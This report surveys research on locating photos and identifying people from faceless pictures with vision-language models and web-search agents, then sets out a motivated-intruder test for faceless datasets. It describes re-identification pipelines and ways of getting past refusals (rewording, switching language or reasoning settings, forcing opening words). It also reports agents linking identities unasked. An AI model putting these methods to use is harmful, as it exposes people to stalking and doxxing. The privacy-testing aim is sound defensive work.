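The other widely quoted figure, a median error of 1.09 km for o3 with tools, comes from a different set of pictures, not a subset of the 500 photos. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) describes that set as showing "individuals photographed at private residences". But the original paper used 50 Google Street View scenes from cities around the United States, with people in view and their faces blurred.

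On those 50 scenes, o3's median error was 6.42 km without tools and 1.09 km with web search. The number of pictures it placed within 564 m of the true location rose from 8 (16%) to 17 (34%). Since Street View is public, web search may have helped more here than it would with a private photo.

Luo and colleagues also tried tools on a sample of DoxBench pictures that o3 had failed on or missed by more than 30 km. The median error fell from 64 km to 27 km. A second attempt alone might have produced some of that gain, because the first had gone badly on every picture in the sample.

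The dataset includes 46 pictures in which the main clue is a reflection, for example in a car door. The researchers had in mind a Japanese singer whose stalker worked out her address from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie. The models did worst on these pictures, placing on average only 3.5% of them within 564 m of the correct location. A photo that shows only hands around a shiny kettle can still contain a reflection of the window opposite.

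### Results for 2026 models

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world and removed any with a famous landmark or an obvious statement of the location. Their method has a model list the clues in a photo, then narrow the location from country to street, helped by web searches. Gemini-3-Flash came within 1 km for 25.7% of the photos and within 25 km for 58.5%. Its median error was 9 km and its mean error 521 km, so it was usually close but sometimes on the wrong continent. Locating each photo cost about 17 cents.

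When the model located a picture to within 1 km, signs appeared in its reasoning 69% of the time, small street fixtures 66% and building style 56%. Climate and vegetation mostly helped it find the right region. Finding the exact location therefore tends to depend on small things that a photographer may not notice.

Removing the clues does not reliably prevent a picture from being located. When Shi and colleagues erased them and tested GPT-5-mini, the share of pictures it located to within 1 km fell only from 17.0% to 10.9%. In tests by Luo and colleagues, o3 named the exact church in the Chinese city of Suzhou when a steel cross was visible, but only the city when the cross was covered. In other pictures that contained several clues, covering one made little difference.

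Jiang and colleagues' test is larger, with 4,536 Flickr photos. Using only the picture, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3% of them within 1 km and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2%. Specialized geolocation systems had looked better on this benchmark because their databases contained other pictures by the same photographers. The best of these systems, GeoRanker, placed 12.1% within 1 km without those pictures, compared with 25.1% using a database of equal size that included them. A general model that anyone can use is now the stronger threat to people whose other pictures aren't in such a database.

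The strongest human players still beat AI models at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, compared with 70 km for the better of the two human finalists in each round. The players had a map but only one minute per round, while the models could look and move around for up to 40 steps.

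Those distances come from a score that drops as the error d grows:

score = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492 km)

The benchmark gives 4,997 points to a guess 1 km away and 4,917 to a guess 25 km away. It mostly rewards knowing which part of the world a scene shows and scores the right street barely higher than the right city, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can find someone's home.

### Personal traits from rooms with nobody in them

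A room can also reveal facts about its owner. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected pictures from Reddit, mostly without people in them. Annotators, who could search the web, recorded what each picture suggested about its poster, such as sex, age, income and place of residence. They dropped anything that the poster's own comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. The best of the seven models tested inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly when given a prompt designed to get past its refusals. Some later papers give this figure as 76.4%.

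In one picture of a student room, GPT-4V recognized the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and guessed that the resident came from Wisconsin. In a picture of a kitchen, it noticed a document too small to read, enlarged that part of the picture, and identified the document as a Colorado tax form. Letting the model zoom in raised its accuracy on precise location from 59.2% to 65.8%.

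The 77.6% accuracy covers only traits that a person had already inferred from the same picture, so it does not measure how much a model can learn about a stranger from a photo. The largest group of labels was sex, which a random guess gets right about half the time. The models' advantage was in speed and cost, since they were about 480 times faster and 117 times cheaper than the human annotators.

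More capable models also did better on this test, which suggests that today's models would score higher, as they do on location. Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, followed up by blurring or masking sensitive objects. This reduced what a model disclosed on most questions, though often only modestly, and slightly increased disclosure on a question about marital status. They used LLaVA-1.5, an old model, and pictures of 11 well-known landmarks, so their result is weak evidence of how well blurring would protect a photo of an ordinary bedroom from a current model.

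### From a street to a household

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), a report by the campaign group and researchers at three universities, says that most people don't know widely available tools can work out where their photos were taken without GPS data. It lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the immediate risks. Luo and colleagues add that a picture of a home exposes everyone who lives there, even if none of them appears in the picture, and that the exposure lasts until they move.

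In an invented example, someone posts pictures of their breakfast that show them only from the neck down. A model locates the view from the window to within 1 km. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, that circle holds about 9,400 people in some 3,900 homes. The window also shows a railway embankment across a row of brick terraces. If one home in 40 has such a view, about 100 remain. On weekday mornings, the pictures show a rowing club's bag by the door. If one household in 50 includes a rower, two homes remain, with perhaps five people in them. A property register or the club's results page could then supply names.

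None of those clues is secret, and the face never appears. But the example depends heavily on the first step, locating the picture. If the model had found only the right city, to within 25 km, the search area would be 625 times larger, and at the same density the same clues would fit about 1,250 homes. Gemini-3-Flash came within 1 km for about a quarter of Shi and colleagues' pictures. For the rest, someone who trusted its answer and followed the same steps would end up on the wrong street and might well find a different rower there.

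### Pictures that reveal little about the place

The high success rates come almost entirely from outdoor pictures. All 525 of Shi and colleagues' photos show outdoor scenes, and Luo and colleagues left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons. The photos in Hotels-50K are closer to ordinary indoor photos, and its model usually failed to identify the hotel even though every hotel was in the database. A white wall behind a plain table fits millions of homes, but a letter on the fridge or a window in the frame makes the photo more distinctive.

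In DoxBench, homes were also harder to locate than public places. The share of pictures located to within 564 m was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes without a recognizable person than for pictures of a person in a public place.

Cropping helps when it removes most of the scene. Stylianou and colleagues covered part of their hotel photos with person-shaped masks, some up to 85% of the picture's height. The largest masks cut the share of correct top matches from 8.1% to 4.2%. A close-up of a rash shows none of the room, so there is no background to match. But cropping out half the scene may do very little against a strong model. When Mao and colleagues showed models only the top or bottom half of each view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%.

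How well a model can locate a photo also depends on where it was taken. Gemini-3.8-Flash named the wrong country for about a third of the street-level pictures in Jiang and colleagues' test. Models probably do worst in places with few public photos to learn from, but the benchmarks also include few photos from those places. Mao and colleagues' map of test locations is largely empty in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, where Street View images are scarce. Only 39 of Shi and colleagues' 525 photos come from Africa, and all of DoxBench's main set comes from California. A stranger using a model may find a photo from a village in Chad harder to locate than one from Los Angeles, but anyone from the village would recognize a local landmark such as its well.

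## What vision-language models add

A vision-language model can work out where someone took a photo, compare the person in it with people in other pictures, and combine clues that mean little separately, such as a uniform, a rowing bag and a view of a railway. Sometimes it can also recall the name of a person whose pictures were in its training data. Keeping the face out of frame removes most of what the model needs to recall a name, much less of what it needs to compare bodies, and very little of what it needs to reason from clues.

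### A model that judges a shortlist

Searching a large gallery with a VLM would take a lot of time and computing power, because the model would have to process every picture. In a November 2026 study, Dominguez-Dager and colleagues searched with two specialist re-ID models, SapiensID and DIFFER, and used a VLM only to assess the candidates they proposed. The VLM was Qwen3.6-27B, a general model that the researchers ran on their own graphics cards without extra training.

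Each specialist model first ranks the whole gallery. If both rank the same person first, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking and doesn't call the VLM. Otherwise, it takes the top eight pictures from each list, removes duplicates, and has the VLM rank the rest.

Suppose the query shows a man called Dev in a grey fleece. SapiensID ranks Ben first and does not place Dev in its top eight. DIFFER ranks Carl first and Dev fourth. Averaging the two lists would probably leave Dev near the middle, but the merged shortlist includes him, so the VLM can move him to the top.

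On CHIRLA, the office recordings of 22 people, the merged shortlist contained the right person for 90.8% of the queries on which the specialists disagreed. These are the rank-1 scores:

| CHIRLA test | SapiensID alone | Both specialists' scores added | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different days | 35.5% | 41.0% | 46.9% |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
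| Same session, person leaves and returns | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Average | 51.4% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

The judge's average gain over SapiensID was 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.3 to 16.8. If the judge had picked the right person every time the shortlist included them, the average would have risen to about 85%.

The judge's score depends heavily on whether the prompt explains the role of each picture. In the "leaves and returns" test with a six-picture shortlist, the judge scored 64.5% when the prompt didn't make clear which picture was the query, slightly worse than SapiensID alone. Adding one sentence that explained each picture's role raised the score to 73.0%. Other wording changes made little difference. Someone who tries a VLM on a few photos with a careless prompt could easily conclude that it can't match people.

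Calling the VLM only when the specialists disagreed cut the number of calls by 40% and had no significant effect on rank-1 accuracy. It lowered mAP by 1.8 to 3.8 points, because nothing re-ordered the lower ranks when the specialists agreed. The reduction in calls matters to someone trying to match thousands of people, but makes little difference for a single photo.

The judge's answers also depend on the order of the pictures. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the shortlist, the judge's first choice stayed the same for only 69–82% of the queries it saw. Average accuracy hardly changed, but a different order might have produced a different name for any one photo. In one failure, the judge treated long hair as a sign of being a woman and moved three correct pictures from ranks 2–4 to ranks 9–11.

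CHIRLA is a small closed set in which faces are often visible, so the 64.4% is not an estimate for photos cropped at the neck. Cropping would probably lower it, since the specialists would put the right person on the shortlist less often and the judge would have less to compare. The result is still relevant to such photos because a general model, with no extra training, recovered some of the accuracy that re-ID models lose on unfamiliar footage.

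### Matching people without a specialist

VLMs can also match people on their own if the gallery is tiny. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMReID-Bench*, gave 15 models a query and four gallery pictures, exactly one of which showed the same person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Ordinary photos (DukeMTMC) | Clothes-changing dataset (DeepChange) |
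|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8% | 49.2% |
| Grok-4 | 24.8% | 29.0% |

The DeepChange column is more useful here, because that dataset's pictures show hair but rarely a detectable face. GPT-4.1 still picked the right person out of four nearly 80% of the time. The test was easier than it could have been. The researchers chose the three wrong people at random, so some must have been simple to rule out by sex or build, and some correct pairs may have shown the same outfit. But every model in the table is now at least a generation old, so current models may do better.

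A rough conversion to larger galleries assumes that a model gives each candidate a similarity score, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that the right person's score is higher on average by a fixed amount. Under these assumptions, 78.6% accuracy with four candidates corresponds to about 35% with 50 candidates and 9% with 1,000. The 92.3% accuracy on ordinary photos corresponds to about 64% with 50 candidates and 28% with 1,000. By these estimates, a VLM working alone would be a serious threat in an office but a weak one in a town, which is why researchers combine it with a specialist model that does the first search.

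Further training makes a VLM more useful for this. Li and Gong (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, showed a VLM pairs of pictures and trained it to answer "Yes" if both showed the same person and "No" otherwise. They chose difficult pairs, much as Myers and colleagues did. The system then turns the model's preference for one answer into a distance:

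distance = e^(n/τ) / (e^(y/τ) + e^(n/τ))

Here y and n are the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and τ sets how strongly the difference between them counts. With τ = 1, the distance is 0.12 if "Yes" leads by 2 and 0.88 if "No" leads by 2. The system combines this distance with the ordinary distance between embeddings and re-sorts the top candidates. Li and Gong report consistent improvements on footage from cameras the system had never trained on.

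### Joining clues from several pictures

Reasoning from clues can identify someone without the second picture of their body that body comparison requires. A lanyard in one photo might show an employer's colours, and a letter on a table in another might show half an address. Somebody who knows that both photos come from one account can combine these clues.

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 VLMs on questions about 40 invented people. Each person had ten pictures and a written description, connected by faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel details. Some questions tested perception, for example by asking a model to find a bank card in a picture and copy its number. Others tested reasoning by asking it to decide whether two pictures belonged to the same person, match a picture to a text, or follow a chain from a face to a place to an identity.

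Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 87% on reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83%. Perception scores were much lower, with the best model at 58%. The researchers conclude that reasoning contributes most to the risk to individuals. The gap between reasoning and perception scores is weak evidence for that, because copying a number exactly and answering a question about two pictures are different kinds of task.

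Reasoning clearly helps when the model is held fixed. The "thinking" versions of three Qwen3-VL models, which reason before they answer, scored 3 to 4 points higher than the ordinary versions. A prompt asking for structured reasoning raised Llama 4 from 85% to 91% and Qwen3 from 86% to 93%. The models linked most of the records without this help, though. Model size mattered even less than reasoning. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 87.1%, and one eight times larger scored 87.4%.

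These scores don't measure how often an attacker could identify somebody from real photos. Sun and colleagues built the clues to fit together, whereas real albums have gaps, other people's belongings and misleading details. Many of the links were also faces or names, which a careful photographer would have left out.

#### Privacy chains

Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025), in *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, automatically built profiles from separate pictures. A VLM first answers fixed questions about each picture, such as where a tattoo is or what a person is wearing, and the answers go into a database. A language model then searches the database and writes a story about one person or object, and it can add details from the web. The researchers call the result a privacy chain.

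One study tested six older open models on about 11,000 pictures of 100 celebrities, 1,500 pictures of cars and 1,451 of tattoos. The tattoo set is the closest to photos that keep the face out of frame, since many of its pictures are close-ups of skin. When the models were simply asked to describe the picture, between 36% and 86% of their answers mentioned a tattoo in a way that the researchers counted as a leak. But a description such as "a woman with a butterfly tattoo" fits many women.

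The researchers gave examples of the chains but did not score them for accuracy, and the examples show how the method can go wrong. One chain places a koi fish tattoo on either the person's back or their arm, which suggests that it may have combined photos of two people. Another follows a silver Bentley from a patch of grass to the seaside, although no photo showed a readable number plate and nothing else in the chain establishes that it was the same car. A profile made this way can be convincing even if it combines details about two strangers.

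The weak models aren't much reassurance either. When they reported a number plate, they read all of it correctly only 1.4% of the time, but a more capable model read 87.1% of the plates in the pictures they had flagged.

#### Pictures and words together

People usually publish faceless photos with some text. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) measured how well models infer private traits of invented social media users, with and without the users' pictures. Adding pictures raised the average score for inferring sex from 18.5 to 92.9, while income stayed hard to infer. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) describes a system for linking escort adverts that may come from the same trafficker. When the photos showed no face, a model that used both picture and text consistently did better than one that used only the picture.

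*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), which also uses invented users, argues that privacy risk on social media is best judged across the whole account rather than post by post. For someone who posts faceless photos, this means a caption on the tenth can reveal who they are despite careful framing in the first nine.

### Agents that can search the web

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, over many steps. It can look up the clues it finds and check a suspected identity against public pages. The best evidence on how well this works comes from studies of text rather than images.

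Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt took minutes and cost $1 to $4.

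The same researchers tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had redacted and published. The agent gave names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they had no list of true identities to check against.

They also built a cheaper system for linking large sets of accounts. It extracts facts from each person's posts, finds similar profiles by comparing embeddings, and then uses a language model to reason about the closest candidates. When 99% of the matches had to be correct, the embedding search alone linked 4.4% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, and adding the reasoning step raised that to 45.1%. Like the VLM judge, the system uses a cheap search to produce a shortlist and an expensive model to compare the candidates.

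Agents can also identify people when nobody asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymized source and a named source that described overlapping people. In one set of 20 cases, the instructions asked only for ordinary analysis, but Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16. In another test, GPT-5 had to find one person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users from two film ratings with slightly wrong stars and dates. It succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56–60% for a matching method that experts designed by hand. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, so the choice of model matters a lot when clues are scarce.

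Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much web search contributes to identification. They took 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had a language model write an invented interview with each one, based on their public web pages. The best of 15 model set-ups named 47–48% of the people. Without search, three of the models named 15–28%, presumably because their training data included information about these people. When the right person appeared in the search results, the agents identified them more than 88% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page.

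Hiding names didn't help much. Researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that attackers could identify, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

Both studies probably overstate the risk to an ordinary person. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity. The people in Wen and Li's study had web pages about themselves, and the interviews drew on those pages. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymized interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a minimum, because they may not have been able to confirm every correct match, but it is far below 48%.

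None of these experiments began with pictures, but a VLM can turn an album of faceless photos into a written profile, for example of somebody who rows, lives beside a railway and wears a hospital lanyard. An agent can then search for that person as it would for the author of a forum post. A single picture usually supplies fewer searchable facts than years of comments, so success rates would probably be lower. The difference may be small for someone who posts captioned pictures every day.

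### Names learned in training

Models can also name people without a search. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures, many with people's names beside them. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) showed that someone with a person's name and photos can test whether that person was in the training data. The test worked even for people who appeared fewer than 25 times among 400 million pictures, so it isn't limited to celebrities.

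Webster and Furon's *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (2025) recovered names from photos alone. Their method gives CLIP a face and captions such as "A photo of John Doe", using about a million names from Wikipedia. It accepts the name that CLIP matches most often, but only if that name is far enough ahead of the runner-up. The test covered about 8,000 people, most of whose names appear in the captions of a large public training set.

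With several hundred photos of each person, the most vulnerable version of CLIP yielded names for about a third of people, and fewer than one name in 200 was wrong. With ten photos each, it yielded names for about 19%. The researchers also asked general VLMs to suggest names from a single photo. GPT-4o suggested roughly ten names per person, which included the right one for 52.5% of people. When the researchers used CLIP to filter the suggestions so that 95% of the accepted names were right, they could still name 22.3% of people.

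Webster and Furon then removed parts of the pictures, which originally showed the head and a small area around it. These are the shares of people named when 95% of the names had to be right:

| What the picture showed | CLIP trained on ordinary pictures | CLIP trained on pictures with blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| Head and surroundings | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| Face only | 25.9% | 2.1% |
| Head and surroundings, face heavily blurred | 0.03% | 0.25% |

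When the face was hidden, these models could recall almost no names. Hair and surroundings helped them when the face was visible, but hardly at all without it. This suggests that cropping a photo at the neck helps prevent these models from identifying someone. But none of the pictures showed tattoos or other famous features below the neck, so a model may still recognize someone whose tattooed arm appears in hundreds of captioned photos.

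The right-hand column shows that blurring faces in the training data is not enough to stop a model learning names. Webster and Furon suspect that the blur was too weak. In *The Phantom Menace*, Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024) found that general VLMs also leaked identities, even when developers had used anonymized data for fine-tuning and for connecting the vision and language parts. The vision part had probably already learned the faces, and the later training did not remove that knowledge.

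Caldarella and colleagues also found that the context around a person had little influence on whether a model named them, which fits the table. Their conclusion that simple blurring doesn't solve the problem is also compatible with the table, because its figures near zero are for heavy blurring.

### What models refuse to do

Many developers prohibit their models from identifying people. Webster and Furon quote Anthropic's 2024 policy that, if a picture contains a human face, "Claude never identifies or names any humans in the image". They report that OpenAI also prohibited identification, and that Google's reverse image search usually limited its results for pictures of faces.

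Anthropic's 2024 sentence applies when the picture contains a face, so read literally, it doesn't cover a request to identify somebody from a photo that leaves out the head, a uniform or a kitchen. Companies revise these policies often, so anybody who plans to rely on one should check whether the current wording covers bodies, context and location as well as faces.

Tests show how models respond to different requests, whatever the policy says:

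| Request | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Name a person from a face | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused direct requests but answered a disguised one (Webster and Furon) |
| Give private details about a person from a face | 18 open models refused between about 30% and 97% of the time (*PII-VisBench*) |
| Link records about one invented person | GPT-5 refused 45%, GPT-4o 39%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4%, Llama 4 almost none (Sun and colleagues) |
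| Match a person among four pictures | GPT-4.1 was right 92.3% of the time, so it rarely refused (*MMReID-Bench*) |
| Find where a photo was taken | o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78–85% of the time (Luo and colleagues) |

The models refused most often when asked for a name or private details, and least often when the request looked like an ordinary visual task, such as matching bodies or locating photos. Those are the steps that matter for identifying people in pictures that don't show their faces.

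In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models for 20 kinds of personal information, from eye colour to passport number, about 200 faces. A quarter of the faces belonged to well-known people, and another quarter were generated images of people who don't exist. Meta's Llama 3.2 refused almost nine in ten questions, while Qwen2 refused about a third. Models refused requests for identity numbers and email addresses more often than questions about race or gender. When they answered, 9.1% of the answers about the best-known people contained personal information, compared with 5.3% for people with almost no online presence.

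Some of that information was invented. When asked for the address of a person who doesn't exist, the open model LLaVA-1.5 gave a specific house number and street, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused. Anyone living at an invented address could be harmed by the false identification.

A refusal also says little about what a model could do if it answered. In Sun and colleagues' test, counting refusals as failures made the strictest models look least capable:

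| Model | Right, with refusals counted as failures | Right when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 may have refused the harder questions, which would inflate its 91% score. It refused 43% of the questions in English and 56% in Chinese. Refusals rose to about 68% when the researchers set it to reason more and fell to about 30% when they set it to reason less. Someone who gets a refusal can change the language or settings and ask again.

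Agents add another problem because they can find a person's name and then decline to state it. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions to their agents' prompts, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But 37% of the answers that withheld the name came from agents that had already found it, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. A user who can read the search history may therefore be able to identify the person anyway.

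### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can run it on their own computer. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but once somebody downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see what they ask it or take it back. A licence may forbid identifying people, but it gives the developer no practical way to notice or stop a breach.

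Open-weight models are good enough to matter here. The judge in Dominguez-Dager and colleagues' study ran on the researchers' own hardware, and two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

Training a model to protect privacy before release may not prevent leaks either. *Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) tested several fine-tuning methods that had cut leaks to low levels. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with the first few words the model would have written before fine-tuning, almost all the methods stopped working. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the models' internal representation of the picture except in the last few layers, so it had mostly taught them to answer differently. Anyone running a downloaded model can force those first words because they control its output.

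*DP^2-VL* (2026) warns that a vision-language model fine-tuned on private photos can learn who the people in them are and which groups they belong to. An employer with labelled staff photos, or anyone who copies them, could train a model to recognize the staff. A headless photo is easiest to identify when the person is known to belong to a small group like this.

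## Testing a faceless dataset before release

An organisation can test how well its faceless pictures protect people by trying to identify the people in them. Published scores can't show this because they come from other people, cameras and rooms. Regulators call this a motivated intruder test. myctrl.tools' *SI-19(8) Motivated Intruder*, a copy of a control from a US government security catalogue, describes testers with fixed resources trying to re-identify at least one person in a data release. The ICO tells UK organisations they must use such a test, although its guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

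To illustrate the procedure, suppose a company has filmed 20,000 people cooking at home with head-worn cameras and wants to publish the videos for training robots. The wearers' faces are out of frame. The company tests the release on 300 of them. The company and all its results are fictional.

### Stating the claim

The claim "our videos are anonymous" is too vague to test. The company has to decide whether it is claiming that nobody can link a participant's records, that nobody can name a participant, or both, because each claim needs a different gallery. Testing for linking requires other clips of the same people, while testing for naming requires pictures with names attached.

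The company publishes a participant number with every clip so that researchers can follow one person's cooking over time. Because these numbers link each person's clips, the company can claim only that nobody can name the participants.

Testing a sample cannot prove that nobody could name a participant, and one correct name would disprove it. The company therefore writes down and tests a weaker claim, that a stranger could name fewer than 1% of participants. NIST's *SP 800-188* (2023), a guide to de-identifying government datasets, also relies on a threshold that the publisher has agreed on. Setting the threshold before the test matters because a result of 6% can seem small a week before launch.

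### Choosing the attacker

According to myctrl.tools, testers should specify the intruder's inside knowledge, computing power, money, data and skills. The ICO adds the intruder's relationship to the people in the data, and whether the intruder is looking for a particular person or anyone at all. It lists estranged partners, stalkers, journalists and researchers who want to expose weak anonymization as possible intruders, and AI chatbots as tools they might use.

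NIST warns publishers not to assume that nobody will attack a dull dataset. An attacker may want to embarrass the publisher, or to use the dataset as a step towards identifying people in a sensitive one.

The company tests the dataset against a stranger who has $50,000, six weeks, current models and web search, and who will try to identify any of the participants. It tests separately whether friends and relatives can identify them. NIST notes that re-identification studies don't determine whether someone with intimate knowledge of a person can find them, so a good result against strangers would reveal little about whether a participant's sister could.

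The test should also assume that the attacker knows how the company hid people. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) surveyed tests of face and gait anonymization and found that most assumed an attacker who didn't know the data had been anonymized. That assumption is hard to justify for faceless video, since anyone can see that the face is missing and train a matcher on other faceless video.

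### Building the gallery

The company asks 900 randomly chosen participants to join the test, and 300 agree. With their permission, it collects photos and videos of them that are publicly available online and labeled with their names. It finds some for 210 people. The other 90 stay in the test because the real dataset contains people like them, and any name the attacker gives them will be wrong.

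The company could have photographed all 300 on the day of filming instead, which would have been easier but would have invalidated the test. The matchers could have matched a striped sleeve or a fruit bowl that also appeared in the footage, and so identified many people whom a real attacker could not. When a tester makes this mistake, removing the same-day pictures from the gallery makes the score drop sharply. A same-day picture belongs there only if an attacker could find it, for example because the participant posted a photo of that dinner.

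The company also adds named pictures of about 10,000 people who did not take part, from collections whose consent terms cover this use. Without them, the matchers would choose among only 210 people, which is much easier than searching a town. If the score keeps falling as the tester adds people, the gallery was probably too small. The added pictures should come from similar sources to the participants' own. If they all came from street cameras, a matcher could rule them out by image style without comparing the people in them.

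Hanisch and colleagues warn that testing on a large dataset makes any anonymization seem more effective, because a large crowd contains more lookalikes. Researchers often borrow such datasets from recognition research, but attackers often know something that narrows down who someone could be. Hanisch and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a small group of people who are easy to tell apart. Against one of the strongest face anonymizers, a recognizer was right about 60% of the time with three randomly chosen people and about 90% of the time with three people who were easy for it to recognize.

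Both arguments hold, but for different attackers, so the company uses two galleries. One contains all 10,210 people. The other contains 50 people from the participant's area, for an attacker who has worked out which town the participant lives in. The best system identifies 18 of the 300 participants from the large gallery and 51 from the small one. The company also runs a separate test on 50 people whom its matchers find easy to recognize. That test shows how badly the protection can fail for unusual people, but its results can't be used to estimate the risk for all 20,000 because the company didn't choose them at random.

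### Running the matchers

Before any matching, the company searches the files for names, locations and other hidden data, as NIST advises. It also runs a face detector, which finds a few wearers reflected in oven doors. The detector only checks whether the framing kept faces out, not whether people can still be identified. *SEBA* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) uses a face detector's confidence to judge how natural an anonymized face looks, and measures privacy by trying to recognize the person.

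*SEBA* is free software for testing anonymization, and its procedure also suits faceless video. It splits the people in a dataset into two groups. The attacker trains on one group and tries to identify people in the other, so a matcher can't succeed by memorizing the people it was trained on. The attacker has several matchers and uses whichever works best.

The company follows the same plan. It trains a matcher on clips of 4,000 participants who are not among the 300, and also runs two ready-made body matchers and a hand matcher. One VLM re-orders the matchers' shortlists. Another, with web search, watches the clips and tries to identify the wearer. At least one VLM should be an open-weight model, because a hosted model may refuse to identify people, and its refusals could be mistaken for evidence that the dataset protects them.

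Results from Hanisch and colleagues show why a test needs several recognizers. They tried to recognize 1,000 people whose faces they had anonymized. Every ready-made recognizer scored below 30% on blurred faces, but one they retrained on blurred faces scored above 60%. Eigenfaces, an old method that did worst on clear faces, beat most of the others on blurred ones. Retraining didn't always help. A recognizer trained on ordinary faces did best against CIAGAN, which replaces each face with an artificial one.

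Relying on one matcher can make the choice of anonymization look arbitrary. Zwick, Klemp and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization Using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested ways of hiding whole bodies with a single re-ID model, OSNet. These are its rank-1 scores, where lower means better protection:

| Method | Market-1501 | LaST |
|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 94.4% | 69.6% |
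| Pixelation | 12.3% | 44.7% |
| Masking | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Blurring | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| DeepPrivacy2 (artificial bodies) | 40.8% | 3.4% |
| The researchers' own method | 67.8% | 41.6% |

Pixelation protects people best on Market-1501 and worst on LaST, while DeepPrivacy2 looks poor on Market-1501 and best on LaST. Zwick and colleagues say the test doesn't prove that their method can withstand every algorithm. Their paper doesn't describe retraining OSNet on the altered pictures, so an attacker who did that might identify people more successfully on both datasets.

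If a releaser has blurred or painted over part of the picture, the attacker in the test should also try to undo it. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (*Fantômas*, 2024) trained a model on pairs of clear and anonymized faces and found that 11 of 15 face anonymizers were at least partly reversible. A face that was never in the shot can't be restored, but a blurred letter on the kitchen table might be.

A low score also needs a point of comparison. In the *SEBA* experiment, strong blurring cut recognition to below 40%, and in some settings below 30%, but guessing among the 100 people would have been right only 1% of the time. A score near zero may mean that the software is broken, so the company plants clips of ten staff members whose same-day photos are in the gallery. If the matchers miss those clips, their failure to name anyone else is not evidence that the dataset protects people.

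### People as intruders

Software can't show whether a relative would recognize someone, so the company also needs human testers. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics ran such a test before it published detailed local tables. It recruited 18 people, nearly all of them its own staff. Each had about three and a half hours, one laptop with the tables for their chosen area, another with internet access, and up to £50 for paid websites.

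They made more than 50 claims to have identified somebody and recorded how sure they were. Checkers traced each claim to the original census form:

| Intruder's confidence | Claims that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 100% |
| 20–39% | 89% |
| 40–59% | 62% |
| 60–79% | 33% |
| 80–100% | 53% |

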